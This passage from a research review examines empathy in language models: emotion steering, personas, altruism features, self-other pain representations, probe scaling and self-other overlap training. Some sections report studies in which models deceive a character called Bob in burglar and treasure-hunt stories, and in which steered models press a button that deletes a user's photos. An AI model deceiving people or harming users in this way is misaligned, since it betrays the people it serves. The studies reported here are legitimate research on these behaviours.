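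Ha and colleagues added at most twice the difference between the average high-scoring and low-scoring reply. Jisun's strongest push, expressed in the same terms, was at least three times that difference, so a weak push doesn't explain Jisun's modest results.

The conflict over interpretations is harder to resolve. In Llama, Ha and colleagues found their increase of 1.08 at layer 15, while Jisun found no significant change at layer 16. The studies used different test messages, trained their classifiers separately and chose the words of the replies differently. Any of these differences could affect the result, since the score can flip between 0 and 2, and nobody has varied them one at a time.

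The effect of steering may also depend on where in the text it is applied. In *From Passive to Persuasive*, Chebrolu, Jaidka and Yeo (2025) searched Llama-3.1-8B for the layers and tokens that most affected whether it answered bad news with a word like "devastating" or a word like "fine". For emotional support, the best place was layer 2, at the last 15 tokens. Human raters gave replies steered there 3.53 out of 5, compared with 2.76 when the same vector was added to every layer and token, and 2.54 without steering.

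Chebrolu and colleagues conclude that location is the main problem in steering social behaviour. But adding a vector to all 32 layers is also a much larger intervention than adding it to one, so their comparison can't separate the effect of location from the effect of the intervention's size. Their preferred location also doesn't suit every empathy direction. In the same model, Ha and colleagues found almost no increase in emotional reactions when they steered at layer 3.

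### Directions that oppose each other

Ha and colleagues found that models don't represent the three kinds of expressed empathy independently, so pushing a model towards one can change the others. They compared the directions using cosine similarity, where −1 means opposite. Emotional reactions and explorations were nearly unrelated (0.08 to 0.13, depending on the model). Interpretations partly opposed both emotional reactions (−0.25 to −0.32) and explorations (−0.45 to −0.53).

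The changes in the replies partly followed this pattern. Pushing Llama towards emotional reactions lowered its interpretations score by 0.15, and Jisun found a similar drop of 0.22 with a stronger push. However, pushing it towards explorations raised its explorations score by 0.57 and lowered its emotional reactions score by 0.23, although those two directions are almost at right angles. Ha and colleagues suggest that the different kinds of empathy may compete for space in the reply. A model that uses its second sentence to ask a question has one less sentence for offering comfort.

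Some of the opposition comes from the human replies that the researchers used to build the directions. Suppose that showing understanding adds a vector *i* to a reply's activation and asking a question adds *e*, where the two have equal length and are at right angles. If 20% of the high-interpretation replies contain a question but 60% of the low-interpretation replies do, the difference of means is

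*i* + (0.2 − 0.6)*e* = *i* − 0.4*e*

This direction has a cosine similarity of −0.37 with *e*, even though the model represents understanding and questions independently. This negative similarity reflects the habits of people on Reddit.

To test for this, Ha and colleagues rebuilt Llama's directions from sets of replies matched on the other two scores. The similarity between the directions for interpretations and explorations went from −0.41 to −0.14, and that between interpretations and emotional reactions went from −0.40 to −0.12. Steering with the new directions still raised each target score. Most of the apparent opposition in Llama therefore came from the choice of examples, though the test was run only once, on one model.

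### Other ways to change a model's warmth

Telling a model to play a character can change its expressed empathy much more than steering does. When Ha and colleagues began the prompt with "You are a cynical person" instead of "You are a person", the emotional reactions score fell by 0.55 in Llama and 0.74 in Qwen. They tested ten such personas, including an engineer, a psychotherapist and supporters of each main US political party.

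They then measured how far each persona moved the model's average activation at layer 15, and how much of that movement lay along the three empathy directions. If *d* is the movement and *d*ₑ is the part of it that some combination of the three directions can reproduce, the share is

‖*d*ₑ‖² / ‖*d*‖²

The share averaged across personas was between 2.6% and 3.1%, depending on the model. Ha and colleagues infer that personas change empathy mostly through other mechanisms.

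The 3% figure is weak evidence for that inference. A persona also changes a model's vocabulary, opinions and manner, so most of the movement would be unrelated to empathy in any case. Three random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would capture less than 0.1% of a movement, so 3% is much more than chance would produce.

A second comparison, between steering and personas, is better evidence. In Llama and Mistral, steering changed both the emotional reactions score and the activation's alignment with the emotional reactions direction, while most personas changed the score but had little effect on the alignment. These models can evidently become colder without moving far along the direction researchers found, so a company that monitored only this direction could miss the change.

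### Features that change how much a model gives

Other researchers have started from features found inside the model instead of from labelled replies. In *M-AIDE*, Mirnateghi, Tahir and colleagues (2025) built an automated system that finds and describes empathy-related features as a model processes therapy dialogues. The features in the early layers were mostly low-level, and distinct empathy features appeared in deeper layers. This fits the results from Claude, where the later layers combined words into a judgement about the whole situation.

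In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested features by changing them. They used the Dictator Game, in which a player receives $100 and decides how much to give to a stranger who has no say. Llama-3.1-8B gave 46.4% on average with a neutral prompt, 49.1% when told it was generous and 22.1% when told it was selfish. People give about 28% on average.

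The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find 2,048 features whose activity differed consistently between the generous and selfish prompts. They then reran the generous prompt, replacing some of these features' values with those from the selfish prompt. Replacing 328 features that were relatively more active on reasoning problems reduced giving by 10.3 percentage points. Replacing 327 that were relatively more active on quicker judgements, such as whether a film review is positive, reduced it by 1.0 point.

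Zhang and colleagues also combined the differences into a steering vector and added it while the model responded to a neutral prompt. Positive steering moved giving towards an equal split, and negative steering moved it towards nothing. The vector worked in other games too. In one, a player invests money with a partner who may return some of it, and steering raised the average investment from 16.4% to 43.2% or lowered it to 2.8%. The vector made almost no difference to three numerical puzzles, so it doesn't simply make the model write larger numbers.

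This is good evidence that the features affect generosity, but generosity in this game is different from empathic concern. The recipient is an anonymous stranger who has expressed no need or distress, so there is no emotional state for the model to respond to. The features that mattered also had little to do with emotion. Zhang and colleagues labelled features by the words they made more likely. Changing features linked to strategy, with words such as "equal", "split" and "zero", substantially affected giving, while changing those linked to sentiment, with words such as "sad" and "fun", had little effect. The model appears to be following a rule about fair division, which a person could also do without feeling anything for the recipient.

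Other experiments with money support the same conclusion. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) reports that steering a model along a direction for altruism raised its average gift in the Dictator Game from $15 to as much as $55. Under strong steering, however, the model's stated reasons sometimes failed to match its choices, which would be odd if steering had made it care more about the recipient. *Social Priors* (2026) tested emotion directions in models that had been fine-tuned to be prosocial or antisocial. The two groups differed along all six directions, but shifting the models' activations by up to four times that difference changed the amount they transferred by at most $0.13.

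## Whether one representation serves the model's own distress and other people's

A model can split money fairly or write a warmer reply without being in any emotional state, but affective empathy requires a state that matches the user's. To look for one, researchers first need a candidate for the model's own distress, such as a direction that becomes active when somebody insults the model, and can then check whether it also becomes active when the user is suffering. This is the closest anyone has come to testing affective empathy in language models, and Millidge's argument also depends on one representation responding to both.

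Overlap alone between representations of the model's own distress and other people's is easy to find, because any system that represents the meaning of words will treat "I am in pain" and "she is in pain" as similar. A convincing result needs a direction that tracks what happens to the model in particular and also becomes at least partly active when something happens to the user.

### How far people share each other's pain

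People are the natural benchmark, but researchers disagree about how far people would pass this test. *Empathy for pain involves the affective but not sensory components of pain* (2004) describes an influential early experiment in which volunteers either felt a painful stimulus or saw a signal that a loved one in the same room was receiving one. The anterior insula and part of the anterior cingulate were active in both cases, and this activity correlated with the volunteers' empathy scores. Areas that process the sensory side of pain were active only when the volunteers were in pain themselves. On this view, people share the unpleasantness of another person's pain but not the sensation.

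A brain area can be active both when people feel pain and when they see others in pain, but do different things in each case. Krishnan, Woo and colleagues (2016), in *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns*, point out that these two areas are among the most frequently active across more than 3,500 imaging studies of all kinds. They looked at finer patterns of activity instead. They applied painful heat to the forearms and feet of 28 volunteers and showed them pictures of injured hands and feet. One pattern, from earlier research, tracked the volunteers' own pain. They trained a second pattern to track how much pain the volunteers saw in the pictures.

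When tested on its own kind of pain, each pattern correctly distinguished the more painful of two conditions for every volunteer. On the other kind, the patterns were correct for only 32% and 64% of volunteers, neither significantly different from chance. The weights of the two patterns were uncorrelated across the brain (r = −0.03).

Heat on the skin and a photograph differ in more than whose pain they involve, which could explain some of this separation. Li, Racey and colleagues (2024) later found more in common between the two kinds of pain. In *Can the neural representation of physical pain predict empathy for pain*, they used the brain pattern for a person's own pain to distinguish responses to painful pictures from responses to harmless ones in other brain scans. They still call the question unresolved.

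A companion study, *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary* (Li, Racey and colleagues, 2025), matched the two kinds of pain more closely. An arrow showed whether the volunteer or the experimenter would get an electric shock, and symbols showed how strong it would be. A classifier trained on the volunteers' own shocks detected the experimenter's supposed pain in only three of the eight brain areas tested. Classifiers trained on the experimenter's pain detected the volunteers' own pain in all eight areas but, oddly, couldn't detect the experimenter's pain above chance, so the evidence for a shared representation is modest.

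As many as a quarter of people say they feel pain when they see somebody hurt. In this group, classifiers were worse at telling the volunteer's trials from the experimenter's. The overlap between how people represent their own pain and other people's therefore seems to be partial and to vary from person to person. A model wouldn't have to represent its own pain and a user's identically to resemble us.

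### The current speaker and the other speaker

Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents the current speaker's emotions and the other speaker's emotions along different directions. Sofroniew and colleagues had a model write dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, giving each speaker a randomly chosen emotion. From the activations on each speaker's turns, they extracted one set of directions for that speaker's emotions and another for the other speaker's.

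The direction for the assistant's sadness while the assistant was speaking was very similar to the direction for the human's sadness while the human was speaking. The two directions for the other speaker's sadness were also very similar to each other. But the present-speaker directions were nearly at right angles to the other-speaker directions.

This leaves little room for a shared component. Suppose the present speaker's sadness is represented by *c* + *a* and the other speaker's by *c* + *b*, where *c* is their shared component and the three vectors have equal length and are at right angles. The cosine similarity would be 0.5. A value near zero means that *c* is small or that something else cancels it. Sofroniew and colleagues think the other-speaker directions also contain some of the present speaker's likely reaction, which could cause such cancellation. If that reaction to anger is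 calm, it would offset some of the shared anger.

The two sets of directions nevertheless have the same internal structure, like two copies of a map on separate sheets.

The researchers also replaced "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2" and got almost the same directions, so Claude doesn't seem to have a separate set of emotion directions for itself. The same "sad" direction serves both speakers in turn, representing the user's sadness while the user is speaking and the assistant's while the assistant is. Affective empathy would require the user's sadness to activate the present-speaker "sad" direction during the *assistant's* turn.

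The dialogues don't show whether this happens in Claude's own replies. The researchers assigned the two emotions independently, so the scripted assistant could be excited while the human was miserable, even if Claude would have become sad in response. The near-zero correlation between the user's message and Claude's upcoming reply has a similar limitation, because the researchers wrote those eight messages to call for a reply in a different mood from the user's.

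In a less contrived example, Claude matched the pleasantness of a user's emotion but not its intensity. The user was wildly excited to be talking to an AI. The "happy" vector was active in both the user's message and Claude's reply, while the "calm" vector was essentially inactive in the message but active in the reply.

### Concern or good manners?

The "loving" vector became more active before the reply in all eight cases, which fits concern for the other person better than sharing their emotion. A man who is ignoring his chest pains isn't feeling loving, so the vector can't be a copy of his state.

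But two of the eight messages were about 3,000-year-old honey and a boring sales report, and neither user needed much compassion. If the vector becomes more active whatever the user says, it may reflect a generally friendly manner. If it represents empathic concern, which should depend on need, its activity should increase more for the user whose boss fired them after fifteen years than for the user who wrote about honey. The vector should also affect what Claude does, which researchers could test by suppressing it and checking whether Claude still urges the man to see a doctor.

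In another transcript, Claude's emotion activations look more like concern. A user sent a message full of misused technical terms, such as "sort the data by temporal coefficients". The "afraid" vector became active as Claude reasoned that the user might have symptoms affecting their thinking, and the "loving" vector became active later, as Claude planned a patient reply. The user had expressed neither emotion. The researchers chose this transcript from those that activated their vectors most strongly, so it is only an illustration.

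### A direction for pain that happens to "me"

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, looked for a state that depends more on who is suffering. They count grief, humiliation and repeated failure as pain, as well as injury. For each of 25 openly available models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, they built a difference-of-means direction from sentences about pain and sentences about other things, including fear, anger and harmless bodily sensations. They then filtered out unrelated variation, as in the Claude study.

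They tested this pain direction on 420 short conversations. In some, the user insulted, threatened or manipulated the model. In others, the user was grieving, ill, abused or in crisis. The table gives the average scores in standard deviations, where 0 is a model's average over all 420 conversations. The last row comes from 60 extra messages that were kind to the model.

| Conversation | Pain | Fear | Negative emotion | Sadness |
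|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm aimed at the model | +0.43 | +0.16 | +0.23 | +0.01 |
| The user is suffering | −0.60 | +0.38 | +0.29 | +0.30 |
| Neutral | −0.35 | −0.74 | −0.79 | −0.32 |
| Kindness towards the model | −0.03 | −0.65 | −0.58 | −0.36 |

In all 25 models, the pain direction was more active when the harm was aimed at the model than when the user was suffering. The pain score was lowest (−1.43) in the category where users had migraines, broken arms or kidney stones, lower than in casual chat. The fear and sadness directions were more active when the user was suffering. The negative emotion direction was too, but the difference of 0.06 is too small to mean much.

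If the results are taken at face value, these models recognise a user's distress without entering the state they enter when somebody attacks them, which would be cognitive empathy without affective empathy. Tagliabue and colleagues say the fear and negative-emotion results might allow for "empathy-like behavior", but they didn't test whether the models used this information to help anyone.

The two kinds of conversation differ in much more than who is suffering, so the researchers ran several controls. First, they built a pain direction from static word vectors. It separated painful sentences from others fairly well, but the gap between harm to the model and the user's suffering was at most 0.30, compared with 1.03 in the language models. In one set of word vectors, the gap reversed. Word associations alone therefore don't explain the result.

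The direction might instead track whether the model is addressed as "you", as it usually is in an insult. The kind messages also address the model as "you", and they scored 0.32 above neutral conversations, compared with 0.78 for the hostile ones. About two fifths of the rise seen with hostile messages therefore also appears with kind ones.

In a stricter control, the researchers kept the insult but changed its target from the model to the user, so "You're an idiot" became "I'm an idiot". Pain scores fell in at least 22 of the 25 models for each kind of insult, but between a third and a half of the original rise above neutral remained. Users' suffering in general, by contrast, had a large negative score. The remaining rise could mean that the models partly share the user's state, or that unpleasant words like "idiot" raise the score whoever they are aimed at.

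### Who "me" is

The pain direction seems to track harm to whoever is about to speak. Tagliabue and colleagues swapped the roles, so that the assistant delivered the insults, and measured the direction just before the user's reply. The gap between being harmed and hearing about the other speaker's suffering was almost unchanged, at 0.98.

Giving the next speaker one of nine other identities, including Marie Curie, a nurse, a talking dog and a talking teapot, made little difference either. The gap remained in all 25 models for eight of the identities, and in 24 models for the nurse. When the researchers presented the insults as lines between two characters in a novel, so that the model was neither the target nor the next speaker, the gap shrank to about a fifth of its original size.

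They don't consider these tests conclusive, because a model told that it is a teapot may not take on the role. But the result agrees with the one from Claude, where the emotion directions were also tied to a position in the conversation. If the direction is tied to a position, "the model's own pain" may be the wrong description of it. It could represent the expected feelings of whoever speaks next, which a model needs in order to write their lines.

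### The same harm to different people

Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, retested the pain direction in three of these models and got a less clear-cut result. In matched sentences, first-person pain ("I") moved the activations about twice as far along the pain direction as third-person pain ("she"), each measured relative to other sentences in the same grammatical person. But a direction built only from third-person sentences was still similar to the first-person one (cosine similarity of 0.63 to 0.73).

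This test is similar to the one Li and colleagues gave to people, and the models do much better on it. The first-person direction separated third-person pain from other content with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.97. The direction therefore mostly represents pain in general, with extra weight on the speaker's own.

This is not evidence that the models feel for other people. Tagliabue and colleagues also projected first-person and third-person pain onto the direction they had built from word vectors, and in one set third-person pain scored higher than first-person pain (1.15 against 0.70). A table of word associations thus responds to other people's pain as fully as to the speaker's, since it hardly distinguishes between them. The language models are unusual in how much they separate the two.

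Ferrara also tested 20 insults and threats, changing only the victim. The words were addressed to the assistant, intended for a coworker, or spoken to the user by their partner. In the late layers used to build the original direction, harm to the assistant raised the pain reading well above its level for neutral requests, but harm to the coworker or the user raised it further. Harm to the assistant produced the highest reading only in some early and middle layers. By the last layer, harm to others produced higher readings than harm to the assistant in all three models.

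This contradicts the simple claim that the direction is active for the model's pain but not for other people's. The result probably differs from the original for two reasons. First, Tagliabue and colleagues compared different kinds of suffering, and their direction is especially sensitive to feelings of worthlessness and rejection. Being told that your work is useless fits that description better than having a kidney stone. Second, according to Ferrara, they read the activations mainly in different layers. The new test is also limited because it used only one wording to introduce each victim.

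Ferrara's test keeps the harm the same and changes the victim, so I would give it more weight on whether one representation serves both the model's own distress and other people's. It suggests partial overlap, but the overlap may be only knowledge of what an insult is and that it hurts.

### What the pain direction does to behaviour

If pain in these models worked as it does in people, a model in pain should try to make it stop. Tagliabue and colleagues tested this with three Qwen models, which they first trained to stop replying that an AI has no feelings. They added the pain direction to the activations and made the model choose between two buttons. In one example, the first button would relieve the model's pain but delete the user's poems and the photos of their children, and the second would do nothing.

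Without steering, the 32-billion-parameter model never chose to delete the photos. It did so 15% of the time with a random direction and 55% of the time with the pain direction. This looks like a desperate attempt to get relief, but further tests ruled that out:

- When the button deleted the photos and offered no relief, the model chose it even more often (75%).
- When relief was free, the model chose it *less* often with the pain direction (56%) than without steering (86%).
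- The model pressed the same button again less often if the first press had switched off the steering. But this was almost as true for random directions, so the model was reacting to the end of the steering and not to relief from pain.

When asked which button was better and which was worse, the steered model named the harmful button in both answers on 52% of prompts. The direction therefore seems to disrupt the model's avoidance of harm without giving the model a goal of its own. Sharing someone's pain can motivate people to help, but steering with this direction, the nearest thing to pain in the model, made it more likely to hurt the user. There is therefore no reason to assume that a model would become kinder if a user's suffering activated the direction.

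The effects of strong steering may not reflect what happens in ordinary conversations. Without steering, the model never chose the harmful button in 560 choices across 140 conversations where the user mistreated it.

The researchers also removed the pain directions and replayed 100 hostile conversations. Replies stayed essentially the same in 24 of the 25 models. The exception, the smallest instruction-tuned model, began to treat some insults as jokes. A more relevant test of affective empathy would be to remove the directions while a *user* is suffering and see whether the replies become less caring, but nobody has reported doing this.

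A chatbot's statement that it does or doesn't share a user's pain is poor evidence either way. Ferrara added the pain direction and asked each model whether anything had changed. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model named pain in none of 2,880 steered trials, although a probe could distinguish pain from sadness almost perfectly at the point where the model began its answer. After extra training, the same model could report the added state correctly.

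### Whether the overlap changes with model size

The pain direction doesn't clearly strengthen with model size. Tagliabue and colleagues found that models with 2 billion parameters separated pain from other content about as well as models with 72 billion. The smallest models already scored close to perfect, so larger ones had little room to improve. But the bias towards harm aimed at the model also appeared at every size, and steering produced the same progression from vague discomfort to expressions of worthlessness.

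Ferrara describes harm to the model itself as leading most clearly in the largest of the three models, where it ranked first in 15 of 64 layers (23%). The figure was 21% in a Qwen model less than a quarter of the size and 9% in a Llama model. The ratio of first-person to third-person pain was also nearly constant across the models, between 1.9 and 2.1. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but these don't support Millidge's suggestion that larger models would share more of the representation between their own distress and other people's.

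The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* reports that several independent measures of whether a model is having a good or bad experience agree more closely in larger models. This suggests that larger models have more coherent preferences about what happens to them, but it does not show whether a user's bad experience also counts as a bad experience for the model.

### Training a model to treat others as itself

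Before these measurements, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, tried to create overlap to make models more honest. They were inspired by brain research in which extreme altruists showed more overlap between their responses to their own pain and to other people's, and people with psychopathic traits showed less.

They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whom they were about. In one, the model has the goal of stealing an item and must suggest a room to itself. In the other, Bob has that goal and the model must suggest a room to Bob. Training adjusted the model to minimise

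*L* = (1/*n*) Σ (*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ)²

where *a* and *b* are the outputs of the attention step at one chosen layer for the "self" and "Bob" prompts, and *n* is how many numbers each contains. The loss is zero when the layer's attention output is identical for both.

The researchers then tested the models on a story in which Bob, a burglar, asks where the valuable item is. In the story, the model also wants the item and can deceive Bob by sending him to the room with the cheap one. The researchers also tried two new stories, about a treasure hunt and an escape room, in which the untrained models deceived Bob almost every time.

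| Model | Deception before | Deception after | Treasure hunt, after | Escape room, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 73.6% | 17.3% | 99.7% | 59.2% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 9.4% | 0% | 6.6% |
| CalmeRys-78B | 100% | 2.7% | 0% | 0.5% |

This is a substantial change, since telling the models to be honest had almost no effect. The two larger models lost a little general ability, and the training carried over to new stories much better in them than in the smallest. Size is only one possible reason, because the three models come from different families and the researchers used different layers for each.

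The drop in deception doesn't show that the models came to care about Bob. A model with the goal of getting the valuable item would direct itself to the room that contains it. If training makes the model answer Bob as it would answer itself, it will send him to that room too, which happens to be the honest answer in this story.

The same habit would do harm whenever two people need different things. Suppose the model is playing a character who loves peanut cake, and Bob is allergic to peanuts. If the model recommends the cake to Bob because its character would choose it, Bob could die.

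Carauleanu and colleagues recognised the risk of erasing the distinction between self and other, so they gave the models a story in which the model and Bob had seen the same object in different places, and asked where Bob thought it was. The two smaller models still answered correctly every time, and the largest did so 95.2% of the time. The models could therefore still track Bob's separate beliefs. The researchers didn't test whether the models could track his separate needs or feelings, which matter more for empathy.

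Berg, who worked on the overlap training, later co-authored *The Pain Axis*, which measures how models distinguish themselves from others but doesn't use overlap training. Kuhn and colleagues cite the training as an inspiration but call it "primarily intuition-driven", and note that it relies on correctly finding the model's representations of itself and others. Their food-collecting system learns the other agent's goal separately from its own, so the two can differ.

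Keeping self and other separate also fits the usual understanding of empathy. De Vignemont and Singer count a feeling as empathy only if the person knows it came from someone else. IEET's *Empathy, Mirror Neurons, and the Empathy Pathology* includes emotional regulation in its definition because regulation prevents confusion between oneself and the other person.

Li and colleagues' findings about people who feel others' pain give the objection some support but don't settle it. These people report catching others' emotions more easily, yet they aren't necessarily better at deliberately taking another person's perspective. But they also said they thought about the experimenter more than other volunteers did while the experimenter was being shocked. Some blurring of self and other may draw attention to a person in need, though too much would leave an assistant panicking alongside someone who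 is having a panic attack.

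## How probe results change with model size

Few studies have measured self-other overlap at more than two or three model sizes. There is more evidence on the simpler question of whether a probe can identify the emotion in a text more accurately when the model is larger. Identifying emotions is part of cognitive empathy.

The clearest upward trend comes from Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*. They used about 400,000 short texts in the style of Reddit comments, each labelled with one of six emotions or as neutral. They ran the texts through four sizes of Qwen3 and three of Llama 3, and trained a small neural network to predict the label from the final layer's activation at the last token. They also asked each model which emotion a text expressed. The table shows the percentage correct, where guessing would give 14%.

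| Model | Asked directly | Probe, instruction-tuned model, chat format | Probe, instruction-tuned model, plain text | Probe, base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.0 | 71.7 | 70.4 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.0 | 75.1 | 73.4 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 76.4 | 78.7 | 75.1 | 73.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.7 | 80.6 | 76.5 | 75.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 58.1 | 74.0 | 71.7 | 73.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 75.8 | 76.7 | 71.5 | 75.5 |
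| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.8 | 77.2 | 73.7 | 76.1 |

The sizes are unevenly spaced, so it helps to work out the average gain each time the number of parameters doubles:

gain per doubling = (accuracy of largest − accuracy of smallest) / log₂(largest size / smallest size)

In the chat format, Qwen's probe accuracy rose by 8.9 points over the 3.7 doublings from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, or 2.4 points per doubling. Llama's rose by about 1.1 points per doubling, with most of the gain below 3 billion parameters. Between 3 and 8 billion, it rose by only 0.4 points per doubling. Direct answers improved much faster, by 7.4 points per doubling in Qwen and about 6 in Llama.

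The scores in the Llama plain-text column don't rise steadily with model size. The probe scored 71.7% at 1 billion parameters, 71.5% at 3 billion and 73.7% at 8 billion. The test set held roughly 21,000 texts, which gives each score a standard error of about 0.3 points, so the small dip could be chance. But the 1-billion and 3-billion models differed by 2.7 points when the text was in the chat format, so a researcher who tested only one format could have reported a clear trend or no trend, depending on which format they chose.

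The Llama results also conflict with the paper's general claim that instruction tuning sharpens emotional representations. At every size, the probe did better on the Llama base model than on the tuned model reading plain text.

### Encoding an emotion and naming it

When asked directly, Llama-1B gave the right label 58% of the time, while a probe recovered it from the model's activations 74% of the time. In Llama-8B, the two accuracies were almost equal. Zhang and Zhong suggest that larger models can access most of their emotional information when prompted. If so, larger models are mainly better at using information that smaller ones also encode.

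The results give this some support. Qwen's direct answers improved by 27.8 points between the smallest and largest models, while the probe improved by 8.9. The remaining 18.9 points, about two thirds of the total, came from closing the gap between what the probe could decode and what the model answered. In Llama, closing this gap accounts for more than four fifths of the improvement.

However, the probe was trained on hundreds of thousands of labelled texts, so it could learn how the labels separate anger from disgust, for example, while the models were given only an instruction. A small model may therefore have represented the writer's emotion reasonably well but chosen a different word for it.

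The scoring of direct answers also favors the largest Llama model, Llama-8B. Zhang and Zhong counted only answers in the format they had asked for, and Llama-8B failed to produce one for 6.4% of texts, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3B. If those failures counted as errors, Llama-8B would score 72.0% and Llama-3B 72.9%.

Training Llama-1B on a few hundred examples could test this interpretation more directly. If the model already encodes the emotion and only has trouble reporting it, this training should bring its answers close to 74%. If it needs as many examples as the probe did, the information was there but not in a form the model could readily use.

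### Emotions without emotion words

Keeman compared models with about 1, 8 and 9 billion parameters. The table shows how much AUROC fell when the probe identified the emotion in a vignette, which conveys it through events alone, instead of in a text with emotion words. It also shows how well a probe fitted to one kind of text worked on the other.

| Model | Loss without emotion words (percentage points) | Fitted to emotion words, tested on vignettes | Fitted to vignettes, tested on emotion words |
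|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1B, instruction-tuned | 6.6 | 0.809 | 0.924 |
| Llama-1B, base | 4.6 | 0.852 | 0.961 |
| Llama-8B, instruction-tuned | 1.9 | 0.925 | 0.950 |
| Llama-8B, base | 1.3 | 0.927 | 0.947 |
| Gemma-9B, instruction-tuned | 1.3 | 0.921 | 0.956 |
| Gemma-9B, base | 1.1 | 0.943 | 0.958 |

The loss was much smaller in the larger models, and probes fitted to texts with emotion words transferred better to the vignettes. We would expect this if larger models relied less on vocabulary and more on the situation. Transfer from the vignettes to texts with emotion words showed no such trend, and among the Llama base models it fell slightly, from 0.961 to 0.947.

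Keeman concludes that scale improves every aspect of processing emotion without keywords, and lists three measures that improve. Two of them are effectively the same measurement. One is the loss in the table, and the other is the gap between detecting emotion in a vignette and identifying which emotion it is. Every model scored almost exactly 1 on texts with emotion words and on simple detection, so both measures are roughly 1 minus the vignette score. The three measures therefore provide two pieces of evidence, the vignette score and transfer from texts with emotion words. The improvement in the vignette score is probably real for these texts, since the confidence intervals for the 1-billion-parameter models don't overlap with those for the 8-billion-parameter ones.

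Simple detection can't show a trend in accuracy because even the smallest models had a perfect score. Larger models reached that score at a smaller fraction of the network's depth, 9% to 13% compared with 25% to 38% in the small models, mainly because they have at least twice as many layers. The number of layers needed was only slightly lower, at three to five compared with four to six.

Keeman switched off one layer's attention step at a time and counted how often accuracy on the vignettes fell by more than 20%. This happened for 12 of the 16 layers in the tuned Llama-1B but only one of 32 in the tuned Llama-8B. Keeman infers that larger models spread emotion processing over more layers. They probably do, but each layer is also a smaller part of a deeper network, so switching one off may matter less for any task. Repeating the experiment with a task such as identifying the topic would show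 whether the change is specific to emotion.

Model size had no clear effect on how the models grouped the texts. In four of the six models, activations clustered more by type of text than by emotion. The exceptions were the tuned Llama-8B and the base Gemma-9B, while the base Llama-8B and the tuned Gemma-9B fit the majority pattern.

### Results above ten billion parameters

The upward trends described so far come from models of up to 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) went above that size and found almost no change. It applied the method from the Claude study to Gemma 2 at three sizes, using the same 205,200 stories for each. The table lists the base model's figure first and the tuned model's second.

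| Size | Correlation with human valence ratings | Correlation with human arousal ratings | Share of variation on the valence component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 0.71 / 0.76 | 0.50 / 0.36 | 31.6% / 31.9% |
| 9B | 0.72 / 0.78 | 0.58 / 0.55 | 29.8% / 29.2% |
| 27B | 0.72 / 0.77 | 0.67 / 0.58 | 26.7% / 27.3% |

Before extracting the new data, Hollowell predicted that all three measures would rise. But the match with valence barely changed, and the share of variation on the valence component fell, so differences between emotions were spread over more directions in the larger models.

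The larger models didn't separate emotions any better, although those extra directions might hold finer distinctions, such as the difference between guilt and shame. Hollowell assigned each new story to whichever of the 171 emotions had the closest average activation. Between 2 and 27 billion parameters, accuracy rose by 1.1 points in the base models and fell by 0.3 in the tuned ones. The base models' gain is only 0.3 points per doubling in size, far less than Zhang and Zhong found.

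The correlation with arousal rose with model size, but in the base models the rise depends on a seemingly trivial choice of layer. Hollowell read each model about two thirds of the way through its layers. The smallest has 26 layers, so this came to 17.33, which he rounded to 17. At layer 18, its correlation with arousal is 0.66 instead of 0.50, and almost the entire difference from the 27-billion-parameter base model disappears. Some of the rise remains in the tuned models. Hollowell treats the arousal result as a lead to follow up.

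These stories may be too easy to reveal an effect of model size. When Hollowell matched emotions between sets of stories on different topics, matching by word counts alone was right 88% of the time, and matching by the models' activations was right 87% to 92% of the time. Because vocabulary is enough to do this well, a larger model's better understanding would have little effect on the score.

The pain experiments cover the widest range of model sizes, and their scores show a flat trend as size increases. Near-perfect scores, which leave little room for improvement, may not fully explain this. Tagliabue and colleagues also used sentences written to a rigid template, and scores on new examples of these ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. Larger models had some room to score higher on these examples but didn't clearly do so.

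Other people's pain, which matters more for empathy, was also easy to detect in third-person sentences in all 25 models, with scores of 0.91 to 0.98. Among the models Ferrara retested, the first-person direction detected this pain slightly better in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen (0.96) than in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen (0.93). But a Llama model close in size to the smaller Qwen scored 0.97, so the difference between families was as large as the difference between sizes.

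The flat trend is again partly due to easy comparisons. According to *World Properties without World Models*, static word vectors separated naturally worded pain sentences from everyday statements with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.88, but from sentences about intense positive experiences with only 0.66 to 0.71. A benefit of model size is most likely to appear in comparisons where word vectors perform poorly.

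Shou and Guan studied jealousy in models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Their probes reached nearly 100% in the middle and late layers of every model. But before fitting the probes, they kept only the text pairs that each model had judged correctly when prompted. If a small model fails on the hard cases, this filter removes them and gives the small model an easier test than the large one.

### Why a larger model can score higher anyway

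Where scores rise with model size, the simplest alternative explanation is that larger models have longer activation vectors. Llama-1B represents each token with 2,048 numbers and Llama-8B uses 4,096, so a probe on the larger model has twice as many inputs.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose each number separates texts about grief from other texts by only 0.05 standard deviations, and that the numbers vary independently. A probe that adds up *k* of them separates the two groups by

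*d* = 0.05 × √*k*

With 2,048 numbers, *d* is 2.26 and the AUROC is 0.945, and with 4,096 they rise to 3.2 and 0.988. These AUROCs are close to Keeman's vignette scores for the two Llama sizes, yet in this example no single number became more informative about grief. Real activations overlap a lot in what they encode, so the effect of having more of them would be smaller. The larger model would hold more information about grief, but also about almost anything else.

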